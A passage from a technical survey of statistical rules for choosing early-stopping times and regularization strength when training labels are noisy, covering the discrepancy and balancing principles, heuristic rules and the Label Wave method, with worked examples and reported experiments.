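The results so far assume full gradient descent, which uses all the examples at each step. In practice, people mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example or a small batch chosen at random at each step. Jahn and colleagues analyse the version with one example per step and a constant step size. They assume a linear model with squared error and a known upper limit δ on the noise level.

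They prove that, when the discrepancy principle stops training, the expected squared error of the weights is at most a constant times

ρ^(2/(2r+1)) × δ^(4r/(2r+1))

The number ρ limits the distance from the initial weights to the true ones, adjusted for smoothness. A smoothness of r = 0 here corresponds to 0.5 in Nguyen and Mücke's formula. For r = 0.2, reducing the noise level tenfold divides the bound by about 3.7. In most cases, no method can improve on this rate against the worst noise of that size. The expected number of steps is at most a constant times the ideal number.

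The theorem has four main conditions:

- The eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as 1/j^β for some β above 1, where j is a pattern's rank.
- The truth must not be too smooth: 2r has to be below 1 − 1/β. If the eigenvalues fall like 1/j², r has to be below 0.25.
- The step size must be small enough that a quantity ν is at most 1/4. When every pattern is spread evenly over the examples, ν is half the step size times the average squared length of an input. (It has nothing to do with the ν in the section on random-feature supervisors.)
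- The safety factor C must exceed 1/(1 − ν), which is about 1.14 for ν = 1/8 and 1.33 for ν = 1/4.

The last condition arises because training examples are chosen at random. A step on one example adjusts the weights to fit that example's label, which may be wrong, and disturbs the predictions for the others. These disturbances grow with the misfit. Near the ideal stopping time, the misfit consists mostly of mistakes that the student hasn't copied, and the disturbances can increase its expected square by a factor of up to about 1/(1 − ν). A threshold just above the noise level may then be lower than the typical misfit, so that training stops only when the misfit happens to fall below it by chance.

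In the proof, each step reduces the expected squared error of the weights by an amount proportional to the squared misfit, minus a term for the step size. The noise can increase the error by an amount proportional to the misfit times the noise level. The reduction is guaranteed to be larger as long as the misfit is more than 1/(1 − ν) times the noise level. If C is above 1/(1 − ν), every step before the stopping point therefore improves the weights on average.

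Jahn and colleagues tested how strict this condition is in simulations where about 94% of the noise lay in directions the student could not fit. Within the theorem's limits, all runs stopped. Their median number of steps was less than twice that of full gradient descent under the same rule, and their median error was at most 1% higher. The rule also worked for somewhat smaller safety factors, down to about 1/√(1 − ν).

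Below that, the outcome depended on the eigenvalues. With slowly falling eigenvalues, ν = 1/4 and C = 1.01, 98% of the runs failed to stop within a hundred times the ideal training time. With quickly falling eigenvalues, ν = 1/2 and the same C, the rule did stop, but it took 31 times as many steps as full gradient descent and had 1.7 times the error.

Even full gradient descent did clearly worse than the oracle choice in these simulations. With safety factors in the theorem's range, the discrepancy principle gave errors 1.4 to 1.7 times the lowest possible when the eigenvalues fell quickly, and 1.8 to 5 times when they fell slowly. Much of the threshold was noise that no student could fit, so the size of the misfit was little guide to how much of the truth the student had yet to learn.

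Under the theory of random noise, the threshold should be closer to the true noise level than this theorem allows. It should be within a factor of about 1 + 1/√n, which is 1.01 for 10,000 labels. For stochastic gradient descent with ν = 1/8, the proof requires a factor above 1.14, and the simulations required about 1.07. A much smaller step size would narrow the gap but slow training.

The rule also takes some extra work to use, because it needs the misfit on the whole training set. According to Jahn and colleagues, checking once per epoch would need only minor changes to the proof. Using small batches, reshuffling the data or estimating the misfit from a subsample would need further analysis, and typical fine-tuning does at least the first two.

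### Stopping when the training error reaches the noise rate

For classification, the obvious counterpart of the noise level is the noise rate, the share of labels that are wrong. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, stop training when the training error falls to the noise rate. If 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, training stops once the student's predictions match 8,000 of the labels. If the student learns every correct label before any wrong one, those 8,000 are the correct ones.

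Real students learn some wrong labels early. Suppose that when training stops, the student agrees with 7,200 of the 8,000 correct labels and with 800 wrong ones. Then 90% of the labels it has learned are correct, and it has learned 90% of the correct labels. Song and colleagues call these shares memorization precision and memorization recall, and they think the best time to stop is when the two are equal. The shares have the same numerator, so they are equal when the number of labels the student agrees with equals the number of correct labels. The rule therefore finds this point whatever order the student learns in. But the order does affect how good the student is at that point, and we can't tell how good it is from the training error.

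Song and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, with up to 40% of the labels wrong. After stopping, they continued training on only the examples whose labels the network had already learned, updating this set as they went. At most noise rates, one of the method's two versions had the lowest test error among the seven methods they compared. It beat the other robust methods by 5.1 to 17.0 percentage points with 40% pairwise noise, and by 0.3 to 17.3 points with 40% uniform noise.

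These results are only indirect evidence for the stopping rule, since much of the improvement may come from the second phase of training. The researchers also knew the exact noise rate because they had added the wrong labels themselves. And they report each run's best test error, which can't be found without clean labels.

In a more direct comparison using the same method, stopping at the noise rate gave worse results overall than stopping at the lowest error on 1,000 clean validation images. Song and colleagues expect that stopping slightly before the training error reaches the noise rate would help, because the network starts to learn wrong labels before it has finished learning the correct ones. This would be equivalent to a safety factor above 1. They also found that their network learned wrong labels sooner under pairwise noise than under uniform noise, so the right margin probably depends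 on the kind of error as well as the rate.

A target based on the noise rate alone can also be impossible to reach, because it relies on the student being able to predict every true label. Suppose the supervisor is 60% accurate on a two-class task, and a student trained on clean labels would be 80% accurate. If their mistakes are independent, that student would agree with the supervisor on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of new examples.

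The rule is to stop at 60% agreement, but a student with the best attainable accuracy would reach that level only by memorizing labels. In a single epoch, where every example is new to the student, it might never reach it. The threshold should also allow for the student's unavoidable errors, and someone with only weak labels has to guess how common those errors are.

### Estimating the noise level

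All these rules must be given a noise level. Jahn and colleagues point out that, against worst-case noise, no rule that lacks one is guaranteed to approach the truth as the noise shrinks.

The most direct way to get a noise rate is to check some of the labels. FOOD-101N, a collection of food pictures from the web, has an estimated noise rate of 18.4% and includes a subset of images marked for whether the label is correct. If 20% of a dataset's labels are wrong, checking 100 labels gives an estimate of the rate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and checking 400 reduces the error to about 2.

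With numerical labels, one can estimate σ² by comparing pairs of examples with nearly the same input. If the errors are independent, the estimate is half the average squared difference between the two labels. This method needs no clean labels, but it fails when the supervisor repeats its mistakes. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to the same question would appear to have no noise.

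A similar method for yes-or-no labels compares two supervisors. If each gets a fraction η of the questions wrong and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on a fraction 2η(1 − η) of the questions. Disagreement on 32% of the questions then implies that each has an error rate of 20%.

### What a wrong estimate costs

For the unsmoothed rule with random noise, Blanchard and colleagues' theorem shows that a mistake in the threshold raises the bound on the prediction error by at most four times the size of the mistake. A mistake of order σ²/√n does not worsen the convergence rate, because the noise already fluctuates by that much. With 10,000 labels, staying within that range requires knowing σ² to within about 1%.

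A small set of correct labels can't provide such precision. With Gaussian errors, an estimate of σ² from 100 checked labels is typically off by about 14%. If σ² is 1, the threshold is off by 0.14, far more than a good student's error might be on an easy task. Comparing neighbouring examples across the whole training set could be precise enough, but only if the errors are independent and the true labels change little between neighbours.

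Smoothing should make the rule less sensitive to errors in σ², since it multiplies σ² by N(T)/n. With an effective dimension of 20 and 1,000 examples, the same 14% mistake moves the threshold by only 0.0028. But the multi-scale rule also uses larger scales, where the effective dimension is larger and so is the shift. An estimate of σ² that is too low could therefore still delay stopping considerably.

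For classification, we can count the errors that result from assuming the wrong noise rate. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong. If the experimenter assumes a noise rate of 30%, training stops when the student agrees with 7,000 labels, and the student still disagrees with at least 1,000 of the correct ones. If the experimenter assumes 10%, training continues until the student agrees with 9,000 labels, at least 1,000 of which are wrong.

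Estimates based on two supervisors tend to be too low, because models and people often make the same mistakes. Suppose two supervisors are each wrong on 20% of the questions, and half of each one's mistakes are shared. They disagree on 20% of the questions, so the formula gives an error rate of about 11%. Training would then continue until the student had learned at least 870 of the 2,000 wrong labels.

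## Can the regularization strength be chosen by comparing fits with one another?

The discrepancy principle is based on a fit's misfit to the labels, and near the right stopping time that misfit is mostly noise. In 1990 Lepskii proposed comparing fits with one another instead, a rule now called the balancing principle. Noise that neither of two students has fitted doesn't appear in the difference between their predictions, so the many slow patterns that make the misfit hard to interpret matter much less.

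### How the rule works

A regularized fit can miss the truth for two reasons. The penalty keeps the student from learning part of the truth, and this bias grows with the regularization strength λ. The noise in the labels also moves the fit, but less as λ grows. If A(λ) is an upper bound on the bias and S(λ) is an upper bound on how far noise can move the fit, then

distance from the fit to the truth ≤ A(λ) + S(λ)

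The experimenter can calculate S(λ) from the inputs and the noise level. A(λ) depends on the unknown truth. The best λ lies roughly where the two bounds are equal, and the rule looks for that point as follows:

1. Fit the student at each of a range of regularization strengths.
2. Calculate the noise bound S(λ) for each fit.
3. Start from the weakest regularization and move to stronger ones. Measure the distance from each new fit to every weaker one, at strength λ'. The new fit passes if each distance is at most 4S(λ').
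4. Stop when a fit fails, and keep the last one that passed.

The comparison can be done with few fits. Mücke (2018), in *Adaptivity for Regularized Kernel Methods by Lepskii's Principle*, makes each strength a fixed multiple of the one before, so the number of fits grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. If each strength is double the last, 13 fits are enough for 10,000 examples.

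The rule can detect bias even when its size is unknown, because all the fits estimate the same true quantity, which cancels when one fit is subtracted from another. A weakly regularized fit is noisy but has little bias. If a more strongly regularized fit is further from it than noise could explain, the extra distance must come from bias. An error that all the fits share also cancels, so the rule can't detect it.

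The factor of four follows from the two bounds. Let λ* be the strongest regularization in the range at which the bias bound is no larger than the noise bound. Up to λ*, every fit is within 2S(λ) of the truth. Two such fits, one at λ and one at a weaker λ', are therefore within 2S(λ) + 2S(λ') of each other. This is at most 4S(λ') because the noise bound is larger at weaker regularization. No fit up to λ* can fail the comparison, so the rule never stops before λ*. If the rule goes past λ*, the fit it keeps has passed the comparison with the fit at λ*, so it is within 4S(λ*) of that fit and within 6S(λ*) of the truth.

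### An invented example with five fits

The numbers below are invented. Each fit is a single number, the student's prediction for one input, so that the distances are easy to check. The true value is 5.

| λ | Noise bound | Prediction | Distance to fit at 0.01 | Distance to fit at 0.03 | Distance to fit at 0.1 | Distance to fit at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 5.60 | – | – | – | – |
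| 0.03 | 0.40 | 4.70 | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 5.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 | – | – |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 4.45 | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | – |
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.52 | 2.08 | 1.18 | 1.53 | 0.93 |
| Largest distance allowed | | | 3.20 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The fits at λ = 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 pass all their comparisons. The fit at λ = 1 fails because it differs from the fit at λ = 0.3 by 0.93, which exceeds the limit of 0.40. The rule therefore selects λ = 0.3, which gives a prediction of 4.45.

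The best choice would have been λ = 0.1, which has an error of 0.05, compared with 0.55 for the rule's choice. The biases used to construct the example are 0, 0.02, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, so λ* is 0.1 and the guarantee allows an error of up to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. The rule chose a penalty one step too strong because the factor of four allows for the worst case. With a factor of two, the fit at 0.3 would have failed against the fit at 0.1, and the rule would have kept the best fit. With a factor of one, noise alone would have made the fit at 0.03 fail against the fit at 0.01, and the rule would have kept the weakest penalty, with an error of 0.60.

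### The guarantee for kernel regression

Blanchard, Mathé and Mücke (2019), in *Lepskiĭ Principle in Supervised Learning*, prove a guarantee for kernel regression, where the features are fixed. It covers ridge regression, spectral cut-off and gradient descent with a stopping time. Their noise bound is

S(λ) = (σ√N(λ) + M/5) / √(λn)

Here n is the number of examples, σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the label errors, and M limits how often very large errors occur. N(λ) is the effective dimension from the previous section, here for ridge regression at strength λ:

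N(λ) = Σ ψ_j / (ψ_j + λ)

If this sum is below 1, the bound uses 1 instead. The effective dimension can be calculated from the inputs alone, without any labels.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The effective dimension is about 15 at λ = 0.01 and about 157 at λ = 0.0001. With 10,000 examples and σ = 1, and ignoring the term with M, noise can move the predictions by about 0.04 at the larger λ and 0.13 at the smaller. It can move the weights much more, by about 0.4 and 12.5, because a large change in weights along a slow pattern produces only a small change in predictions.

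Because the weights matter in inverse problems, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues covers both kinds of error. It measures the distance between two fits as

squared distance = average squared difference in predictions + λ' × squared difference in weights

where λ' is the weaker of the two strengths. They prove that a single choice of λ is then nearly optimal for the predictions, for the weights, and for a range of error measures in between.

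A held-out validation set can estimate the prediction error, and choosing λ by that estimate is known to predict almost as well as possible when the labels are bounded and their errors average zero. But the weight error can't be observed on held-out examples, and several values of λ may predict equally well while only one of them gives good weights. Mücke had already shown that balancing the predictions alone also gives nearly optimal weights, and that the method needs no held-out data.

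Apart from a small factor, the squared prediction error shrinks at the same rate as under Nguyen and Mücke's multi-scale rule, and the user again doesn't need to know the smoothness r or the growth exponent b. The squared weight error shrinks more slowly, at the rate n^(−(2r − 1)/(2r + b)). With r = 1 and b = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in examples divides the squared weight error by about 6. For ridge regression, the result holds for r up to 1, since ridge doesn't benefit from a smoother truth.

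Not knowing r and b multiplies the error, before squaring, by a factor of (log log n)³. This factor is about 11 for 10,000 examples and 18 for a million, so it barely affects how fast the error shrinks as n grows. The factor grows faster for the error at one particular input, where Lepski and Spokoiny proved in 1997 that no rule can avoid a factor of order log n.

The amount of computation may matter more. Unlike the discrepancy principle, the balancing principle starts with the weakest regularization, which in early stopping means the longest run. One run can supply all the fits if the experimenter saves checkpoints, but it has to continue well past the best stopping time. Choosing a penalty for a fine-tuned language model takes a separate run for each value of λ.

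### How large the threshold should be

The constants in the theorem are far too large for practical use. With 10,000 examples, 95% confidence and regularization strengths that double at each step, the ridge version allows two fits to differ by almost 2,000 times the noise bound. The theorem also excludes small values of λ, and at this sample size it excludes every value in the range. With 100,000 examples, at most three values remain. The theorem shows how the error shrinks as the amount of data grows, but anyone applying the rule has to choose a smaller threshold.

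In the classical proofs for random noise, the threshold also includes a factor that depends on the noise level, and the guaranteed error is larger by a logarithmic factor. Bauer (2010), in *Applying Lepskij-Balancing in Practice*, points out that people who use the rule leave out the noise-dependent factor and don't see the logarithmic loss. He explains this with a model in which the noise is Gaussian and the size of the truth in each pattern is also a Gaussian random number, which tends to be smaller for slower patterns.

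In this model, the rule can make two kinds of mistake. It may reject a fit that has little bias, because noise happened to move the fit a long way. The probability of this falls very quickly as the threshold rises. It may also accept a fit with a large bias, because the missing parts of the truth happened to be small. As fits get further from the best one, the probability of this second mistake falls faster than the error grows, so large mistakes are too rare to affect the average much.

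A faster version of the rule starts from the strongest regularization, compares each fit only with the next weaker one, and keeps the first fit that is close enough. In the invented example, with the factor of four, this version would also choose λ = 0.3, but would need only three fits instead of five. Bauer proves that its expected squared error is at most a constant times the lowest possible, with no logarithmic factor and no need to adjust the threshold for the noise level. In large numerical experiments on inverse problems, the constant was at most about 2.

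This guarantee holds on average over random truths, so it may not hold for a particular task. Bauer's model would make the three-pattern example in the second section unlikely, because a large part of the truth there lies in a very slow pattern. In that example, two neighbouring fits might agree closely even though neither has learned the slow part, and the fast version would then stop too soon. The original rule is safer here because it compares each fit with all the weaker ones.

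The noise bounds may also be unknown. Bauer suggests splitting the data in half and fitting each half with the same λ. The truth and the bias cancel in the difference between the two fits, and half that difference estimates how far noise moves their average. If one fit predicts 5.3 and the other 4.5, the estimate is 0.4. He proves that the fast version keeps its guarantee with this rough estimate, although with worse constants.

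The same method could provide noise bounds for a fine-tuned language model, where no simple formula for them exists. It would require two training runs for each λ, and the bounds would reflect only random label errors, since one supervisor would make the same systematic mistakes in both halves.

### A test on deep networks without target labels

The nearest test on deep networks concerns domain adaptation, where a model has labels for one kind of data (the source) and has to work on another (the target), for which it has only inputs. A model might learn from labelled book reviews, for example, and then have to judge reviews of kitchen appliances. A common method trains the network to minimize

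error on the source labels + α × distance between the two domains

The distance compares the network's internal representations of source and target inputs. A larger regularization strength, α, makes these representations more alike but may remove information the network needs. Someone has to choose α without target labels.

Dinu (2024), in *Parameter Choice and Neuro-Symbolic Approaches for Deep Domain-Invariant Learning*, includes a 2021 paper by Zellinger, himself and others that adapts the balancing principle to this problem. It starts from a known bound:

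target error ≤ D(α) + E(α)

D(α) measures the distance between the domains after training. It can be estimated without target labels and usually falls as α grows, so it takes the place of the noise bound. E(α) contains the remaining errors, including one that depends on the target labels. Nobody can calculate E(α), but it never exceeds some constant B.

The rule trains a network for each α and measures how often two networks give different answers on the unlabelled target inputs. A network passes if its disagreement with every network trained with a smaller α' is at most

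D(α') × (2 + 2B/D(0))

The rule keeps the largest α that passes. The threshold is easy to meet here too. The paper's bound has B = 3, and if D(0) has its largest possible value of 2, the multiplier is 5. Two networks can't disagree on more than 100% of the inputs, so no comparison can fail until the distance between the domains falls below 0.2.

The researchers used three datasets. Transformed Moons is an artificial two-class problem in which some target inputs lie where there are no source examples. Amazon Reviews contains positive and negative reviews of four product categories (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances), which form 12 source-target pairs. MiniDomainNet contains images of five kinds of object in six styles, such as sketches and paintings. On the first two datasets, they tried 12 values of α and trained ten networks for each.

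They compared the rule with importance-weighted validation, which scores each network on held-out source examples and gives more weight to those that resemble target inputs. This breaks down where the target inputs resemble no source example. They also tested deep embedded validation, a refinement that makes the weighted scores less erratic. The table gives the average error on the target data for three ways of measuring the distance between domains:

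| Data and distance measure | Source training only | Importance-weighted validation | Deep embedded validation | Balancing principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons, maximum mean discrepancy | 20.5% | 19.9% | 33.9% | 15.7% |
| Moons, adversarial classifier | 17.7% | 17.7% | 16.9% | 11.5% |
| Moons, central moment discrepancy | 20.5% | 19.8% | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| Amazon, maximum mean discrepancy | 27% | 25% | 25% | 22% |
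| Amazon, adversarial classifier | 28% | 28% | 32% | 27% |
| Amazon, central moment discrepancy | 28% | 24% | 25% | 21% |

On Transformed Moons, the balancing principle had an average error of 15.2%, compared with 15.1% when α was chosen using the target labels. In one illustrated case, importance-weighted validation selected α = 0 (no adaptation), while the balancing principle selected the best value, α = 1. On MiniDomainNet, the balancing principle had the lowest average error with central moment discrepancy, but all three rules did about equally well with maximum mean discrepancy.

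These results show that comparing networks with one another can work even when the theory's assumptions hold only roughly. But on Transformed Moons the error varied by several percentage points between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The source labels were also correct, and the difficulty came from a change in the inputs, so the results don't show how well the rule works when a supervisor makes mistakes. Dinu notes that the rule may do badly when the bound on the target error is loose or when the correct labels differ too much between the domains.

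### A different amount of regularization for each input

A single regularization strength may not suit every input. If the true function changes quickly in one region and slowly in another, the fit should be more flexible where the function changes quickly. In *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, Banerjee and Sarkar (2026) train a separate small network for each new input, using only the k nearest training examples. A small k gives a fit with little bias but a lot of noise, so k acts as a regularization strength, which they choose with Lepskii's rule.

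For a given input, the method starts with the smallest neighbourhood and enlarges it until the prediction differs too much from an earlier one. It provably adapts to the smoothness of the function around each input and to the number of dimensions in which the inputs actually vary. The proof assumes independent Gaussian label errors with a known noise level.

Its constants are again too large to use. The theory assumes that the true function stays between −1 and 1, yet it allows a prediction to differ by more than 70 from one based on 640 neighbours. In their main experiments, Banerjee and Sarkar replace the theoretical limit with

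estimated noise × √(log n / k)

where k is the size of the smaller neighbourhood. They estimate the noise from the differences between the labels of neighbouring examples. With 10,000 examples and a noise level of 0.5, the limit is 0.48 for 10 neighbours and 0.06 for 640.

The first test used 1,000 examples from a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end and slowly at the other. Networks trained on five neighbours had a median squared error of 0.003, compared with 0.023 for one network trained on all the data. Choosing the number of neighbours, k, separately for each input gave a lower median error than either.

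The results of the larger experiments were less clear. With one input variable and 10,000 examples, the local networks with the best activation function had the lowest median error on one of four test curves, and other statistical methods did best on the other three. On all four curves, two of the four versions of the local network did better than every network trained on all the data. With 30 input variables and 2,000 examples, the local networks were never the best, and in one of the four tests every version did worse than all the competing methods.

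In the one-variable tests, the rule reached the largest neighbourhood available, 640 examples, for 52 to 88% of the inputs without any prediction failing. For those inputs, the limit set the neighbourhood's size, not the rule. Banerjee and Sarkar acknowledge that allowing larger neighbourhoods might change the comparison.

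## Can a rule work with neither clean labels nor a known noise level?

The discrepancy principle requires knowing the noise level, and the balancing principle requires knowing how far noise can move each fit. Someone with only weak labels may know neither. Bakushinskii proved in 1984 that no rule can work in the worst case without such information.

### Why the data alone are not enough in the worst case

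In *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto*, Becker (2010) gives the theorem in its usual form. A rule that uses only the data can approach the true cause as the noise vanishes if and only if the problem is not ill-posed. A problem is ill-posed when very different causes can produce almost the same data.

The proof is short. Suppose such a rule exists for an ill-posed problem.

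1. Exact data are a special case of noisy data, with noise of size zero. Given exact data, the rule must therefore return the exact cause.
2. Because the problem is ill-posed, there are two causes, A and B, that differ by 1 although their exact data differ by only a millionth. There are further pairs whose data are closer still.
3. If the rule receives the exact data of B, it must return B, by the first step.
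4. The same data could also come from cause A with noise of a millionth. In that case the rule must return something close to A.

The rule can't do both, so no such rule exists. Knowing the noise level would distinguish the two cases, since it is zero in one and a millionth in the other.

The theorem does not apply directly to a student, for two reasons. First, it requires infinitely many patterns. The lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) point out that it does not rule out data-only rules for finite problems, although such rules necessarily depend on the dimension. Second, it concerns the weights. If only the predictions matter, the trivial rule of fitting the labels exactly converges, because the error of a student that copies its labels vanishes as the noise does, but this does not help when the supervisor's error rate stays at 20%.

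### Random noise can reveal its own size

The proof relies on noise that looks exactly like part of a cause, and independent random errors rarely look like that. They spread evenly over all the patterns, so one can estimate their size from the slow patterns, which contain little of a smooth truth. Becker proves that Bakushinskii's theorem does not carry over to statistical noise in general. Whether some version still holds depends on which probability distributions the noise may have.

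Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018), in *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto*, need to know almost nothing about the distribution, but they measure the same thing n times. The measurements must be independent, follow the same distribution with a finite variance, and be right on average. The experimenter averages them and estimates the noise left in the average:

estimated noise = √(Σ‖measurement − average‖² / (n − 1)) / √n

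With 25 measurements that each have a standard deviation of 2, the estimated noise in the average is about 0.4. The experimenter then applies the discrepancy principle to the average, lowering the penalty in steps until the misfit is no larger than the estimated noise. As the number of measurements grows, the probability that the estimate misses the true cause by more than any given amount goes to zero, at nearly the best possible rate.

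The average squared error may still fail to shrink. In a counterexample from Harrach and colleagues, the estimate is far too low with a probability of at least 1 in 10ⁿ. This is very rare, but when it happens, the penalty falls below 1/100ⁿ and the errors are large enough to dominate the average. The researchers therefore offer an optional emergency stop, which ends the search once the penalty reaches 1/n.

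If a single supervisor repeats its mistakes, its labels would again appear to have no noise. The rule would then keep lowering the penalty, and only the emergency stop would prevent the student from fitting the wrong answers exactly.

### Three rules that use one set of labels

Generalized cross-validation, due to Wahba, starts from the idea of removing one label at a time, fitting the student to the others, and checking how well it predicts the missing label. For ridge regression, nobody has to refit anything, because the error on a removed label equals the ordinary misfit divided by 1 − h, where h measures how strongly the student's prediction for that example depends on the example's own label. For early stopping, this is only an approximation. The average of h over all n examples is N/n, where N is the effective dimension. Generalized cross-validation uses this average for every example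 and picks the fit with the lowest

score = average squared misfit / (1 − N/n)²

Suppose there are 1,000 examples. A fit with an average squared misfit of 1.00 and an effective dimension of 20 scores 1.00/0.98², or 1.04. A closer fit with a misfit of 0.90 and an effective dimension of 100 scores 0.90/0.90², or 1.11. The rule selects the first fit because its score is lower.

The noise level drops out because of how noise affects the misfit. If the label errors are independent with variance σ², the average squared misfit is, in expectation,

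σ² + prediction error − 2σ²N/n

The last term is the apparent improvement from fitting noise, and dividing by (1 − N/n)² roughly cancels it when N is much smaller than n. This leaves the prediction error plus σ², which is the same for every fit. Jahn (2022), in *Discretisation-Adaptive Regularisation of Statistical Inverse Problems*, counts cross-validation among the rules that are almost optimal for random noise, though it takes more computation than the discrepancy principle because it compares many fits. The justification fails if errors recur across similar examples, because the remaining labels then help to predict the mistake in the removed one, as they do with a weak validation set.

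The quasi-optimality criterion, which Tikhonov and others proposed in the 1970s, compares fits with one another. Each penalty is a fixed fraction of the one before, and the rule chooses the point at which the fit changes least:

minimize ‖fit at λₖ₊₁ − fit at λₖ‖, where λₖ₊₁ = q × λₖ and q is below 1

*Heuristic parameter-choice rules for convex variational regularization based on error estimates* (2010) gives this version along with the classical one, which minimizes the size of λ × (rate of change of the fit with λ). The fit changes at strong penalties because the student is still learning the truth, and at weak penalties because it is learning noise. The rule picks a penalty in between, where the fit is most stable. Unlike the balancing principle, it has no threshold, so it needs no noise bound.

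A small change between successive estimates can be misleading if the noise happens to be small in a few neighbouring patterns. Proofs for quasi-optimality therefore assume that the noise is irregular, which roughly means that enough of it lies in the slow patterns. *The quasi-optimality criterion in the linear functional strategy* (Kindermann, Pereverzyev and Pilipenko, 2017) shows that Gaussian noise almost surely meets this condition in mildly ill-posed problems, where the eigenvalues fall gradually. Gaussian noise does not meet it in severely ill-posed problems, where the eigenvalues fall exponentially, because each step in λ brings in only a few new patterns and eventually the noise in them is close to zero by chance.

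Even where the condition holds, the guarantee is weaker than for the balancing principle. *Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Tikhonov Regularisation with Weakly Bounded Noise* (2018) proves the optimal rate for ridge regression only at the highest smoothness its theorem covers, unless the true solution meets a further condition. *Regularization independent of the noise level* (2007) proves that, for spectral cut-off, quasi-optimality achieves the best rate on average. This is consistent with Bakushinskii's theorem, which concerns the worst case.

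The Hanke-Raus rule uses the misfit. In its simplest form it chooses the fit with the lowest

score = size of the misfit / √λ, or √t × size of the misfit for a stopping time t

Noise of total size δ can move the weights by up to about δ/√λ. Once the student has learned the truth, the misfit is roughly δ, so the score estimates this bound. At stronger penalties, the misfit also includes the part of the truth the student hasn't learned, which raises the score. A refined version for ridge regression combines the misfits of two successive fits. *Convergence of Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Convex Tikhonov Regularisation* (2019) shows that both versions and a form of quasi-optimality belong to one family of rules computed from misfits.

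The Hanke-Raus rule suits small errors that the student can hardly fit. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* reports that a class of such rules converges if no cause could have produced the noisy data exactly. The rule is less suited to independent errors in a large dataset. More labels would reduce the noise in the weights and allow a weaker penalty. But the average squared misfit stays near σ² however many labels there are, so the rule gives much the same penalty.

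The three rules behave differently in the two-pattern example from earlier sections, where the supervisor adds a slowly learned mistake, 0.5 e2, to the truth, e1.

| Rule | Training stops near | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle choice | t = 4.6 | 0.0006 |
| Discrepancy principle, correct noise level | t = 2.25 | 0.011 |
| Quasi-optimality, comparing predictions | t = 6.2 | 0.0009 |
| Hanke-Raus | no low point between the start and the end | – |
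| Generalized cross-validation, many examples | end of training | 0.25 |

With many examples, N/n is close to zero, so generalized cross-validation just minimizes the misfit, which favours the longest run. The Hanke-Raus score has no minimum because the supervisor's mistake is too large. If the mistake were 0.1 e2, the score would have one near t = 3.2.

Quasi-optimality comes very close to the oracle choice, but only if the search stays between about t = 0.03 and t = 420, because the student also changes very little at the very start and after it has fitted everything. With random noise in many slow patterns, the student would nearly always have another pattern left to fit, so the upper limit would matter less. The rule would still stop at t = 6.2 if 0.5 e2 were part of the truth.

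### Label Wave

The best-known rule of this kind for deep networks also looks for a calm point. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* calls it Label Wave. After each epoch t, the experimenter counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the epoch before, and averages this count over the last k epochs:

smoothed count = (PCₜ + PCₜ₋₁ + … + PCₜ₋ₖ₊₁) / k

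PC stands for "prediction changes". Training stops at the first local minimum of the smoothed count, with a patience parameter to skip small fluctuations. Because the count compares predictions with each other, the labels affect the rule only through training.

The count falls at first, as the network learns the task and its predictions settle. It rises when the network starts to fit wrong labels, because fitting them disturbs its other predictions. After this point in the paper's main example (CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise), the network no longer gave stable predictions for more than half of the correctly labelled training images. Later the network memorizes individual labels and the count falls again, so the rule takes the first minimum, not the lowest.

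Label Wave resembles quasi-optimality, with epochs in place of penalties, but quasi-optimality compares fits whose penalties differ by a constant factor, while Label Wave compares fits one epoch apart. In the linear model with fixed features, the size of the change from one epoch to the next always shrinks, so it has no minimum before the end of training. This model is only loosely comparable to Label Wave, which counts changed classes instead of measuring the size of the changes. Still, the rise in that count, which Label Wave depends on, probably comes from networks changing their features. The theory of quasi-optimality therefore does little to justify Label Wave.

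The evidence for Label Wave is experimental. The paper's tests cover seven image collections, a set of news articles, several network types, and three kinds of label error:

- uniform random flips, at rates from 10 to 80%
- flips that depend on the image, at the same rates
- real errors by human labellers (about 20 to 40% of labels in versions of CIFAR) and errors in images gathered from the web

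The paper reports that the epoch Label Wave chose was less than one percentage point from the best epoch's accuracy in every setting. A couple of entries list the chosen epoch as better than the best one, so the decimals deserve little weight. Being close to the best also matters less when every epoch is poor. On CIFAR-10 with 80% image-dependent noise, the best epoch had an accuracy of 20.6%, and the one Label Wave chose had 20.1%.

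The paper also compares Label Wave with stopping on held-out noisy labels, using seven training methods. The margins, in percentage points of clean test accuracy, all favour Label Wave:

| Images and noise | Share of training data held out for validation | Label Wave's lead |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 5% | 0.2 to 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 30% | 2.1 to 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 5% | 0.7 to 1.4 |
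| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 30% | 3.3 to 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% image-dependent | 10% | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% image-dependent | 10% | 1.5 to 3.3 |

Much of this lead probably comes from extra training data. Label Wave trains on all the examples, while the validation runs hold out up to 30% of them, and the lead grows with the share held out. An experimenter could recover most of that benefit by using the validation split only to choose the number of epochs and then retraining on all the data. In a further test, both rules used the same subset of 250 to 16,000 examples, and Label Wave still ranked the epochs more accurately.

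Label Wave does not work when there is little or no label noise, because the network then never goes through the unstable stage. The paper argues that early stopping is hardly needed in that case. Strong regularization could also prevent the unstable stage and make the method fail.

### A comparison without the extra training data

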